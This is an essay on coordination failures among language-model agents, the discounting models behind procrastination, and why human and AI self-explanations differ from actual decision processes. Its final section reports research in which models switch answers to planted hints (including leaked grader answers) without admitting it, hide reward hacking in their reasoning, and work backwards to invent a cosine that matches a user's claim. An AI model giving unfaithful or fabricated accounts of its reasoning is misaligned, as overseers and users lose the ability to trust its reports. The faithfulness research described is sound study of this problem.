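In computer science, a deadlock occurs when each process holds something that another needs and none lets go. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers, who sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat, so if they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a language model play the philosophers. Copies of GPT-5.2 acting at the same time deadlocked in 25 per cent of games, and copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 90 per cent. Philosophers that moved at random deadlocked in 13 per cent. These models have since been superseded, and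 each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, so the gap between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini, which had done worst.

| Condition | Games that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| A rule about which fork each philosopher takes first | 0% |
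| An instruction to vary the timing at random | 0% |
| An instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

The dining philosophers compete for forks, but they can all eat if they take turns. They get stuck because identical models in identical positions tend to make the same move. Random timing works here because it breaks that pattern, but it does little against an attractor.

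Waiting too much can also cause a stall. When the philosophers moved one at a time, Gemini never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60 per cent of games. About 36 per cent of its actions in those games were to wait, compared with 11 per cent of Gemini's. The explanation must be different from the one for an attractor, though the two look a little alike from outside, because nothing was adding up the philosophers' forecasts.

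Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found dependency loops in more practical work, where the subagents are language models that each do part of a job. One job was to build a version of the video game Doom for a simulated processor. The agent that built the program didn't have the processor's memory layout, and the agent that tested it kept rebuilding and waiting for a version that fitted that layout. Both were working toward a running game, but neither made progress.

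In the low-scoring runs they examined, Yuan and colleagues found such loops more often when several agents shared a task whose parts were tightly connected. A single agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 77 per cent of a set of command-line tasks, while three existing methods of dividing the work among agents completed 67 to 71 per cent. Dividing the work often helped on everyday tasks whose parts were easier to separate.

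Agents that never get stuck waiting for one another can still fail to agree. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a programming language that prevents agents from waiting for one another's messages in a circle. In its example, two models compare their diagnoses of a patient until they agree. The program still needs a limit on the number of rounds, because the models could keep disagreeing even if every message arrived as it should.

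Groups of agents can fail to agree even when none of them cares what the answer is. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with, giving them no reason to prefer any number. In 600 games without saboteurs, only 41.6 per cent ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds, and most of the others ran out of time. Larger groups did worse. With the larger of the two models tested, merely mentioning that saboteurs might be present cut the success rate from 75 to 59 per cent.

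Both models were small and came from the same family, so stronger models might do much better. The decision rule can also make up for some of the models' weakness. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agreement was restored in groups where every agent could communicate with every other by adding standard filters from distributed computing, which discard extreme proposals before each update.

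Such groups may fail more often by agreeing too early than by stalling. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 1,913 records of groups that agreed too early without checking, and 834 of groups that kept switching or splitting between answers.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) studies a situation closer to the conflict between Work and Rest. Networks of models repeatedly chose colours and tried to persuade their neighbours, and in one game with 20 agents they never agreed. ChatGPT chose a different colour from most of its neighbours less often than any other model did, and it earned the highest payoff. But these agents could see their neighbours' choices and change their own, whereas each egocentric subagent in Pac-Boy kept forecasting as if it alone controlled the agent's actions.

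## Why would the agent plan to act and then delay?

An agent can also choose a good action, set a day for it, and put it off when the day comes. This can happen even if no subagent changes its opinion or cares too much about the present.

This example leaves out Caution and gives Work and Rest equal weight. They agree on how unpleasant writing the essay is, but they discount the future at different rates. Work's discount factor is 0.9, so an unpleasantness of 10 counts as 9 a day beforehand. Rest's is 0.5, so the same unpleasantness counts as 5. The essay's unpleasantness is 10 if the person writes it on Monday and 14 if they write it on Tuesday, when they will have forgotten some of the reading. The arbiter averages the two subagents' discounted values for each day and picks the day with the lower average.

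| | Work | Rest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday: write on Monday | 9.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| On Sunday: write on Tuesday | 11.34 | 3.50 | 7.42 |
| On Monday: write today | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| On Monday: write on Tuesday | 12.60 | 7.00 | 9.80 |

On Sunday the agent plans to write on Monday, but on Monday it decides to wait, even though Work still prefers Monday and Rest still prefers Tuesday. Unlike an attractor, this delay doesn't depend on subagents wrongly expecting to be in charge.

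The agent changes its plan because Rest's gain from waiting grows more than Work's loss does. On Sunday, Work would lose 2.34 by waiting and Rest would gain 1.50. By Monday, Work's loss has grown only to 2.60, while Rest's gain has doubled to 3. This reversal happens only if Tuesday's cost is between about 13.2 and 14.3. If it is lower, the agent plans to wait from the start, and if it is higher, the agent writes on Monday.

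Rest discounts the future so steeply that Work dominates any decision about the far future. For the agent as a whole, a day's delay multiplies the weight it gives an outcome by 0.70 if the delay starts now, by 0.76 if it starts tomorrow, and by 0.90 if it starts in ten days. The agent is therefore present-biased, although neither subagent is. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) shows that with many subagents whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on an outcome t days away is 1/(1 + t). Psychologists have long used this kind of curve, a hyperbola, to describe impatience in people and pigeons.

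### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

A different way of combining the subagents might seem to solve the problem. In the published version of *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved that no other way will do if it has to meet these conditions:

- The members all experience the same stream of outcomes over time. Each discounts at a constant rate, and at least two have different discount factors.
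- The group ranks streams by a smooth utility function (one that is twice continuously differentiable).
- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- The group is time consistent. Its ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a day later, and doesn't depend on days when the streams are identical.

Such a group must have a dictator. The group's discount factor must equal some member's, and only members with that discount factor can influence its choices. This result applies to any single team with mixed discount factors, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every combination of rankings.

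An obvious solution is to give the agent one discount factor of its own, say 0.7. This works for a single task. On Sunday the agent plans to write on Tuesday, because it values the lost enjoyment at 6.86 units for Tuesday and 7.00 for Monday. On Monday it still prefers Tuesday, by 9.80 units lost to 10. The solution fails when outcomes fall on several days. Suppose a change of schedule would bring 12 more units of enjoyment today, 35 fewer tomorrow and 25 more the day after. Work values the change at 12 − 0.9 × 35 + 0.81 × 25 = 0.75, and Rest also values it at 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.7, the agent values it at −0.25 and rejects a change that both subagents want. Jackson and Yariv's proof uses changes of this kind, which take enjoyment from the middle of a period and add it to both ends.

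Voting avoids the reversal, because no subagent changes its vote as the day approaches. But Jackson and Yariv also show that majority voting over such streams produces cycles, like the one with the film and the tax form, whenever a group has at least three members and no majority shares a discount factor. In an earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, they applied their result to individuals and concluded that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent.

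### People choosing for a group

Jackson and Yariv (*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, 2014) tested whether people show the same bias when they combine other people's time preferences. According to their 2011 working paper, 60 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payments to a group of three. The experimenters built each member's discount factor into the payments, so nobody had to wait for any money.

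In one pair of choices, a member with a discount factor of 0.2 and another with 0.9 could each get the value of 105 tokens now or 160 tokens one period later. The third member got 80 either way.

| | Member at 0.2 | Member at 0.9 | Total for the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| 160 one period later | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 one period later | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 two periods later | 6 | 130 | 136 |

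More than a third of the subjects took the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second, as someone who maximises the total would. Across all such pairs, 75 per cent of subjects were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. The others reversed in the opposite direction or in both directions. About a third of the subjects chose as if only the total mattered, and the rest also seemed to dislike unequal payments.

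The experiment shows that ordinary people become present-biased when they try to be fair to members with different discount factors. It can't show that people's own procrastination arises this way, because the experimenters supplied the conflicting preferences. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the final payments, with no dates or tokens. (Extra sessions that did show the tokens produced much the same choices.)

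### Carrying the weights forward

Millner and Heal (2018) object in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that both the theorem and the experiment conflate separate properties. An agent is *time consistent* if it still prefers on Monday what it planned on Sunday. Its preferences are *stationary* if, on any given day, delaying two options by the same amount never changes which one it prefers. They are *time invariant* if the agent ranks the options ahead of it by the same rule every day.

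Any two of these properties imply the third. A team with different discount factors can't be stationary unless it has a dictator, so it must give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume invariance, so their team must be inconsistent. Millner and Heal instead let the weights change. Each day, the arbiter multiplies each subagent's weight by that subagent's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

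If Work and Rest start with weights of 0.5 each on Sunday, multiplying them by their discount factors gives 0.45 and 0.25 on Monday, or about 0.64 and 0.36 after rescaling. Waiting now costs 14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5), or about 10.6, and writing costs 10, so the agent keeps to its plan. These two figures are Sunday's 7.42 and 7.00 divided by 0.7, so Monday's comparison always agrees with Sunday's. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Ma, 2023), a correction with the same title as the original paper, points out that this rule is the only consistent one if all the discount factors differ, as they do here, but that some mixed teams have other consistent rules.

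The drawback is that impatient subagents lose power. Rest's weight falls to 15 per cent by Wednesday and below 2 per cent by the following Sunday, so Work would almost entirely control a new project that started then. The arbiter could restore equal weights for every new project, but then somebody has to decide what counts as new. If Monday counts as a fresh start, the loss from waiting is 9.8 again and the agent doesn't write the essay.

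Millner and Heal argue that such a loss of power can be fair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who share an inheritance equally at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave the twins equal weight and ignored the past would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would object that Ada has already had her share. Rest, however, has had no extra enjoyment between Sunday and Monday that would justify giving it a smaller say.

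Millner and Heal also describe a nation that has found oil, where each generation decides how much to extract. They think it more realistic in this case that each generation starts with a fresh set of weights, because different people decide each time. A person may be like the twins, with the same subagents present throughout, or like the nation, with a new decision-maker each day.

Millner and Heal's simpler criticism of the experiment is that its subjects made one-off choices, and nobody asked them later whether they wanted to change their minds. The results are therefore strong evidence against stationarity but provide little evidence about consistency. For evidence from real groups, Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. It rejected a model with a single discount factor but found that weights shifting over time fitted the data well. Adams and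 colleagues took this to mean that differences in patience make households inconsistent, while Millner and Heal interpret the same households as following consistent plans.

### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats a person as a succession of decision-makers. According to *The Government Within*, an essay on his book *Breakdown of Will*, his starting point is that people and other animals discount the future hyperbolically. Ice cream is easy to resist in a shop down the road, harder in the freezer, and hardest in a bowl on the table. The person on Sunday can't give orders to the person on Monday, but each can predict what the other will do. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish in a single round but all do better if they keep cooperating.

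In this account, a choice is also evidence about later choices. Someone who breaks a resolution to write on the planned day has less reason to expect to keep it next time. Suppose a second task, just like the essay, is due on Tuesday and would be more burdensome on Wednesday. For the agent with the averaged weights, delaying only the essay reduces the total burden by 0.2. If Monday's choice settles both, the burden is 10 + 7 = 17 for doing both on time and 9.8 + 7.42 = 17.22 for doing both a day late, so the agent writes. Even if Monday's choice doesn't fully settle Tuesday's, the agent writes if delaying on Monday would raise the chance of delaying on Tuesday by more than about 48 percentage points (0.2 / 0.42), because delaying the second task would add 0.42 to the burden from Monday's point of view.

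On this view, willpower is the skill of seeing single choices as parts of a series. It is fragile because the person can always decide that Monday was an exception. The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is imperfect, since Tuesday's self can't punish Monday's self. Monday's self has a reason to cooperate only because it cares somewhat about the future and expects its choice to affect it.

*Akrasia as a collective action problem*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes a related argument. In its example, Maud sets her alarm for 6 a.m. and then keeps hitting the snooze button. The Maud who gets up bears the whole burden, while the Mauds later in the day share the benefit. Sleeping in is like pollution, which harms people other than the polluter. The post suggests that Maud could "legislate" through willpower, negotiate by rewarding herself with a hot shower or a nice breakfast, or "deputize"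 a friend to hold her to the plan.

The comparison explains why the morning self has a poor incentive, but not how much it cares about the other selves, which determines whether Maud gets up. One commenter objected that the brain does not contain miniature people who can negotiate. Another problem raised in the comments was how to reward or punish one subagent without affecting the rest, since Maud's selves share a body and a breakfast meant for the morning self goes to all of them.

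In the planner–doer models that Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin introduced in 1981, a far-sighted planner cares about the person's whole life, while each doer cares only about its own moment and controls what the person does then. The planner can use effort to change what a doer wants, or it can remove options in advance. Jackson and Yariv note that these models describe a conflict between present and future selves, while in their own model several selves choose together.

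The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that the length of the delay depends on whether people foresee their own present bias. Suppose the essay takes 10 units of effort on Monday, 14 on Tuesday and 19.6 on Wednesday, when it is due. A naive agent puts it off on Monday because it expects to write on Tuesday. On Tuesday it compares 14 with 0.7 × 19.6, or 13.7, and puts it off again. It ends up spending 19.6 units of effort, although each delay looked slightly better than writing that day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses such series of decisions, which can serve a person's lasting concerns very badly.

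A sophisticated agent with the same discounting foresees that it would delay again on Tuesday. So on Monday it chooses between writing now, with a burden of 10, and writing on Wednesday, with a burden of 0.53 × 19.6, or 10.4, from Monday's point of view. It writes on Monday. If the essay were due on Tuesday, it would wait until then, because it could not delay again.

### Telling the explanations apart

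| Account | Who disagrees | What should reduce the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Patient and impatient subagents that choose together | Carrying the weights forward, or letting one subagent decide |
| Ainslie | Successive selves | Seeing today's choice as a sign of later ones |
| Planner–doer | A lasting planner and the doer of the moment | Effort by the planner, or fewer options |
| O'Donoghue and Rabin | Today's self and a later self whose choices it may misjudge | A correct forecast of later delays |

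A person's choices over a short period can't distinguish these explanations. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model multiplies the value of everything after today by β, and also by δ for each day of delay. With β = 0.925 and δ = 0.757, tomorrow gets a weight of 0.70 and the day after 0.53, the same as in the average of Work and Rest. The models differ more at longer delays, because the averaging agent becomes more patient about outcomes further away. It gives an outcome a week away a weight of 0.24, compared with 0.13 in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model. An experiment that covered enough different delays could in principle detect this, though real discount curves are much noisier than the example.

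People's behaviour is less uniform than any of the accounts suggests. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) had people choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and measured consistency, stationarity and invariance separately. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. The remaining quarter fit Millner and Heal's idea of shifting weights, since they kept to their choices even though their preferences depended on how far off the rewards were. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. Averaging with fixed weights can't explain them, because it produces inconsistency only by breaking stationarity. Their preferences must have changed between dates for some other reason.

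Halevy's experiment may also have missed some present bias because it used money as the reward. People can save or borrow money, but they feel the effort of a task when they do it. Experiments tend to find more present bias over work than over money.

Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing two days ahead and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect than when it was only possible that it would. The averaging account doesn't explain this difference. If each choice has a one-in-ten chance of counting, the arbiter multiplies every cost by 0.1 and its decision stays the same. Certain, immediate work must affect people in some way that a weighted average of discounted costs leaves out. The simple form of O'Donoghue and Rabin's model doesn't explain the difference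 either.

*Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* (Kölle and Wenner, 2021) found that people were present-biased when they scheduled tasks for themselves but not when they scheduled them for someone else. Subagents might still explain this if Rest cares only about the person's own effort and takes no part in other decisions. But a single agent that finds its own immediate effort unpleasant would explain the result equally well. The subjects in Jackson and Yariv's experiment were present-biased when choosing for others, presumably because those others had conflicting discount factors.

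Averaging is mathematically enough to produce present bias, but the human evidence doesn't show that it is the usual cause. None of these experiments measured or changed the subagents inside a person.

### Deadlines and commitment devices

A *commitment device* is an arrangement a person makes in advance to penalize or prevent a later change of plan. Ainslie's classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The LessWrong post mentions websites that hold people to their goals. Its author saw no place in the analogy for a tax on harm to others, but a deposit that Maud loses by sleeping in works much like such a tax.

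In the essay example, a small penalty is enough to prevent the delay. If the agent is penalized on Tuesday for writing that day, any penalty above about 0.29 makes waiting worse than writing on Monday. If the penalty comes a week after Monday, it has to be above 0.82, because the agent discounts it more. A prompt reminder from a friend may therefore work better than a lower mark at the end of term.

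The agent must also accept the fine early enough. It would accept on Sunday, since it plans to write on Monday anyway, but on Monday morning it would refuse. If the essay is due on Tuesday, a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.42 on Sunday to make sure that it writes on Monday. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it doesn't expect to delay, so the people who most need a commitment device may be the least willing to sacrifice anything for one. Still, people whose choices about work show more present bias are also more likely to want a binding commitment.

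An outside deadline helps even the naive agent, who doesn't foresee the delay. That agent writes at the last moment whatever the deadline, so moving it from Wednesday to Monday cuts the cost from 19.6 to 10. Moving the deadline only to Tuesday makes the sophisticated agent worse off, because that agent then writes on Tuesday instead of Monday. In a proofreading experiment that Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published in 2002, people with evenly spaced deadlines did best, people who set their own deadlines did less well, and people with a single deadline at the end did worst. These results fit the idea that people partly foresee their own delays.

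If the delay comes from averaging, a commitment device also favors Work over Rest. Rest preferred Tuesday even on Sunday, so binding the agent to the plan for Monday gives Work what it wanted and Rest nothing. This may be right for an essay, but a person who bound every evening this way would hardly ever rest, even though each commitment would seem reasonable in advance, when Rest's objections count for little.

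A rigid commitment can override even a wish that all the subagents share. If the person wakes up ill on Monday and writing would cost 20, both Work and Rest prefer to wait, but someone who has arranged to spend the day locked in the library has to write anyway. A fine of 1 makes waiting cost 10.5, which is enough to get the essay written on an ordinary Monday but still lets the person pay the fine and stay in bed when ill.

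## Why do the agent's explanations differ from how it decided?

A deadline, a nap or a private draft might help the person write the essay, depending on why they haven't written it. Asking them may not reveal the reason. When every subagent had a veto, the person said "I was too tired", although Rest would have accepted the short session and Caution had blocked it.

A *self-report* is the agent's statement of what it did and why. It can be wrong even if no subagent is lying, because the part of the agent that produces it may not have access to the subagents' votes.

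### From the vote to the story

Suppose the person has a fourth part, a reporter, which answers questions about the agent's behaviour but has no vote. It has access to the agent's actions and circumstances, such as the time of day, but not to the subagents' values, votes or vetoes. This evening, its only information is that it is late and the essay is unwritten.

The reporter has to answer from general knowledge about why people leave essays unwritten. Suppose the cause is tiredness on 60 per cent of such evenings and fear of a bad result on 30 per cent. "I was too tired" is then the best guess. But this person may be more fearful than most. If Caution's veto is the cause on 80 per cent of the evenings when they don't write, the guess is wrong at least 80 per cent of the time, and the reporter gets no signal that would correct it.

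Listeners' reactions can make explanations even less accurate. If friends accept tiredness as an explanation 90 per cent of the time and fear only 50 per cent, a reporter that learns only from their acceptance will settle on tiredness, even if it has evidence of fear. Suppose the reporter gains 1 point for each accepted explanation and loses 2 whenever someone exposes a false one. If fear was the real cause and the chance of exposure is q, blaming tiredness scores 0.9 − 2q on average, while telling the truth scores 0.5. The truth scores higher only if q is above 20 per cent, and other people can rarely check a claim about someone's motives.

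A single reason also leaves out the competition between subagents. Under the weighted sum, the agent chose the short session. Without Work's values, it would have rested, by 38 points to 28, and without Rest's, it would have written all evening, by 46 to 34. Removing Caution's values would not have changed the choice. "I wanted to make some progress" explains why the person didn't rest, but not why they didn't write all evening.

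Repeating a false explanation can change later votes and so produce the behaviour it describes. Suppose that each time the person claims to be too tired for evening work, Work lowers the values it puts on writing now and on the short session by a fifth. After four such evenings, Caution's fear passes and the arbiter goes back to the weighted sum. The short session would once have won with 52 points, but now it gets 37.8 and resting gets 38. The person therefore rests, even though the explanation was false on all four evenings.

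### Ignorance, inference and concealment

A false or missing explanation can come about in different ways, and two changes help to tell them apart.

| | What the reporter has | What it reports | If it gets the vote record | If awkward answers stop being costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No record of the votes | "I don't know" | It can give the real reason | No change |
| Honest inference | No record, but general knowledge | Its best guess | It can give the real reason | No change |
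| Strategic concealment | The real reason | Something more acceptable | No change | It can give the real reason |

People can easily mistake a reporter's honest guess about a decision for knowledge, because the reporter can state it as confidently as a memory. They can also easily mistake it for a lie, because such guesses often flatter the person making them. Even when the reporter is honest, the agent as a whole may not be, if another part controls what the reporter can access.

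*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes an agent of this kind. Its "master" stands for the unconscious parts of the mind and wants health, sex, status and power. Its "slave" stands for the conscious parts and controls everything the agent does and says. The master cannot act directly, but it can give the slave pleasure or pain and change what the slave wants. The slave is normally unaware of the master.

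In Dai's example, the master makes the slave obsessed with number theory as a route to status. When asked, the agent says it loves mathematics for its own sake. Later it has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and goes into politics. The model also covers people who seek power for altruistic reasons and lose their altruism once they have it. They were sincere beforehand, because the slave was altruistic until the master changed it.

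The mathematician's answer is true, since love of mathematics did lead the agent to study it, but it doesn't explain where that love came from. One commenter doubted that a status-seeking master would choose mathematics, because few people gain status that way. Another objection was that the master can't freely control pain. If it did, it could switch pain off under torture, when pain serves none of its goals.

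Dai's model leaves out akrasia, because the slave always acts on its own values. *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Scott Alexander, 2010) extended the model by giving the unconscious part control of action. The conscious part mostly supplies speech that makes the person look good, and it sincerely believes what it says. A person who never acted on their professed values would soon lose other people's trust, so the unconscious part acts on those values just often enough to convince other people and the conscious part that they are sincere.

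Alexander once crossed a street to avoid a beggar. Refusing to give would have weakened his belief that he was compassionate, and giving would have cost money. Crossing the street avoided both, as long as he didn't notice why he was doing it.

One commenter compared the model to epicycles, the circles ancient astronomers added to keep a theory of the planets working, and argued that evolution could more easily have made people better liars. Others pointed out that some people openly pursue selfish goals, and that much of what stays out of consciousness, such as background noise while reading, has nothing to do with reputation. Alexander himself could not explain why people sometimes criticise their own unconscious, as when someone afraid of flying calls the fear silly.

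In a reply to one of these commenters, he predicted that the reasons people give would be only loosely related to their decisions and often invented afterwards. Psychologists had been testing that idea for decades.

### Split brains, stockings and swapped photographs

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied P.S., a teenager whose surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. They flashed a picture of a chicken claw to the left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to the right half. P.S. then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right half of the brain controls.

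The shovel matched the snow, but the half of P.S.'s brain that could speak had not seen any snow. When asked about his choices, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In the table's terms, his explanation for the shovel was an inference made in ignorance, though he gave no sign of guessing.

Split-brain research depends on a small number of patients, all with a long history of severe epilepsy, and P.S. was unusual among them because the right half of his brain understood a good deal of language. Later findings complicate the idea that the operation creates two separate minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that two patients could indicate where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, either by speaking or by pointing with either hand, although they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Gazzaniga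 and others replied that one half of the brain may pick up cues from the other through small movements of the body. Either way, surgery had cut the usual route for the missing information, so we can't tell from the shovel story how often people with intact brains invent reasons.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked them directly.

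In another study, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They tended to explain their answer by saying Tide was well known or they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read about an experiment often named the same causes as the participants. If participants could observe their own reasons, they should have had an advantage over the outsiders.

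Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps. Including cases where they claimed afterwards to have suspected something, the figure was at most 26 per cent.

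Some explanations mentioned details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Explanations of swapped and genuine choices differed little in how specific, emotional or certain they were, so a listener could not have told an invented reason from a real one by how it sounded.

### When people do know their reasons

The reasons people gave for their genuine choices may still have been true. The participants had to explain an outcome that someone had secretly changed, and the choice was between two strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 but had a trained interviewer guide some participants back through the moment of choosing. Those participants detected the swap 80 per cent of the time. They had evidently kept some memory of the decision that simply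 asking them why didn't bring out.

The stocking experiment is also a harder test of self-knowledge than it seems, because each shopper saw one arrangement and made one choice, while the researchers found the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers. Critics have suggested that people examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. A shopper who did that would be right to say they had compared quality, and would have no reason to think of position.

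People explain their choices better when they weigh features they can easily name. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between options with several features, and estimated from the choices how much each feature had influenced them. The participants' reports matched these estimates fairly well. Self-reports therefore seem most reliable when the person was attending to the cause, and least reliable when the cause was something like the order of items on a table.

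There is also evidence that an invented explanation can change later choices, as it did for the person who kept saying they were tired. In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people who received the wrong photograph were more likely to choose that face when the same pair came up again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that changing people's answers to political questions without their noticing shifted their attitudes for at least a week, and that the shift was larger if they had argued for the false answer.

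### Explanations by language models

With language models, researchers can test explanations thousands of times. A *reasoning model* writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. The working is *faithful* if it includes the things that determined the answer. A common test is to add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer and its working never mentions the hint, the working is unfaithful because it leaves out a cause of the answer.

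Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried similar hints on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each type of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the working acknowledged the hint's influence.

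| Hint | Answers that switched to match it | Working acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

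The first row resembles the feedback from explanations to later votes, because a false statement about the model's own past changed what it did next. The models also acknowledged this influence the least. Chance can't account for most of the switches. Each type of hint had 5,976 trials. In a sixth condition, which reordered the options without giving a hint, only 186 answers moved to the target.

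Acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with no clear relation to size. But the rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the rate rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent under a second method that accepted any mention of the professor, presumably because a model can mention the professor's opinion without admitting that it followed it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

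Young also searched for keywords related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the workings but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young reads this as systematic suppression. That may be right, but the model was told to select exactly one answer, and a short answer omits most of the working whether or not the model is concealing anything.

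How a model learns to explain itself may depend on what it is rewarded for. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with reward models, which score whole responses, makes explanations less faithful. This fits the example of the reporter that learned to blame tiredness because listeners accepted it. But rewarding correct results doesn't guarantee honest explanations either. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

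Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, such as "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and justifies each answer differently. Reasoning models did this less often, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

In a few cases, researchers have compared an explanation with the computation. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added two-digit numbers, they found parallel paths, including one that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* explains that Claude learned to do arithmetic and to describe it separately, learning the descriptions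 from text people had written. Claude seems to have inferred its explanation honestly, with no motive to conceal anything.

In another, more troubling trace, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find a cosine that it couldn't calculate and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the parts of the network involved in the division, the model became less likely to give that figure.

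### What a model can put into words

A model may be unable to report some of what it computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal patterns a model can report. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in the model's internal activity that would most increase its tendency to produce that word, then or later, on average over a thousand texts. They call the patterns made from a few of these directions the "J-space".

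They then split the internal patterns for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a typical pattern's variance. In one test, the model silently picked an item, such as a sport, and then named it. When they replaced the inside part with another item's, that item was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with only 5 per cent when they replaced the outside part.

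The same information could affect behaviour by a route that the model's reports didn't use. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

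The researchers found a similar result for line length. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no count of characters appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count did appear, and the model answered 46. When they changed the count in the J-space, the model answered 65 instead, but its line breaks didn't move.

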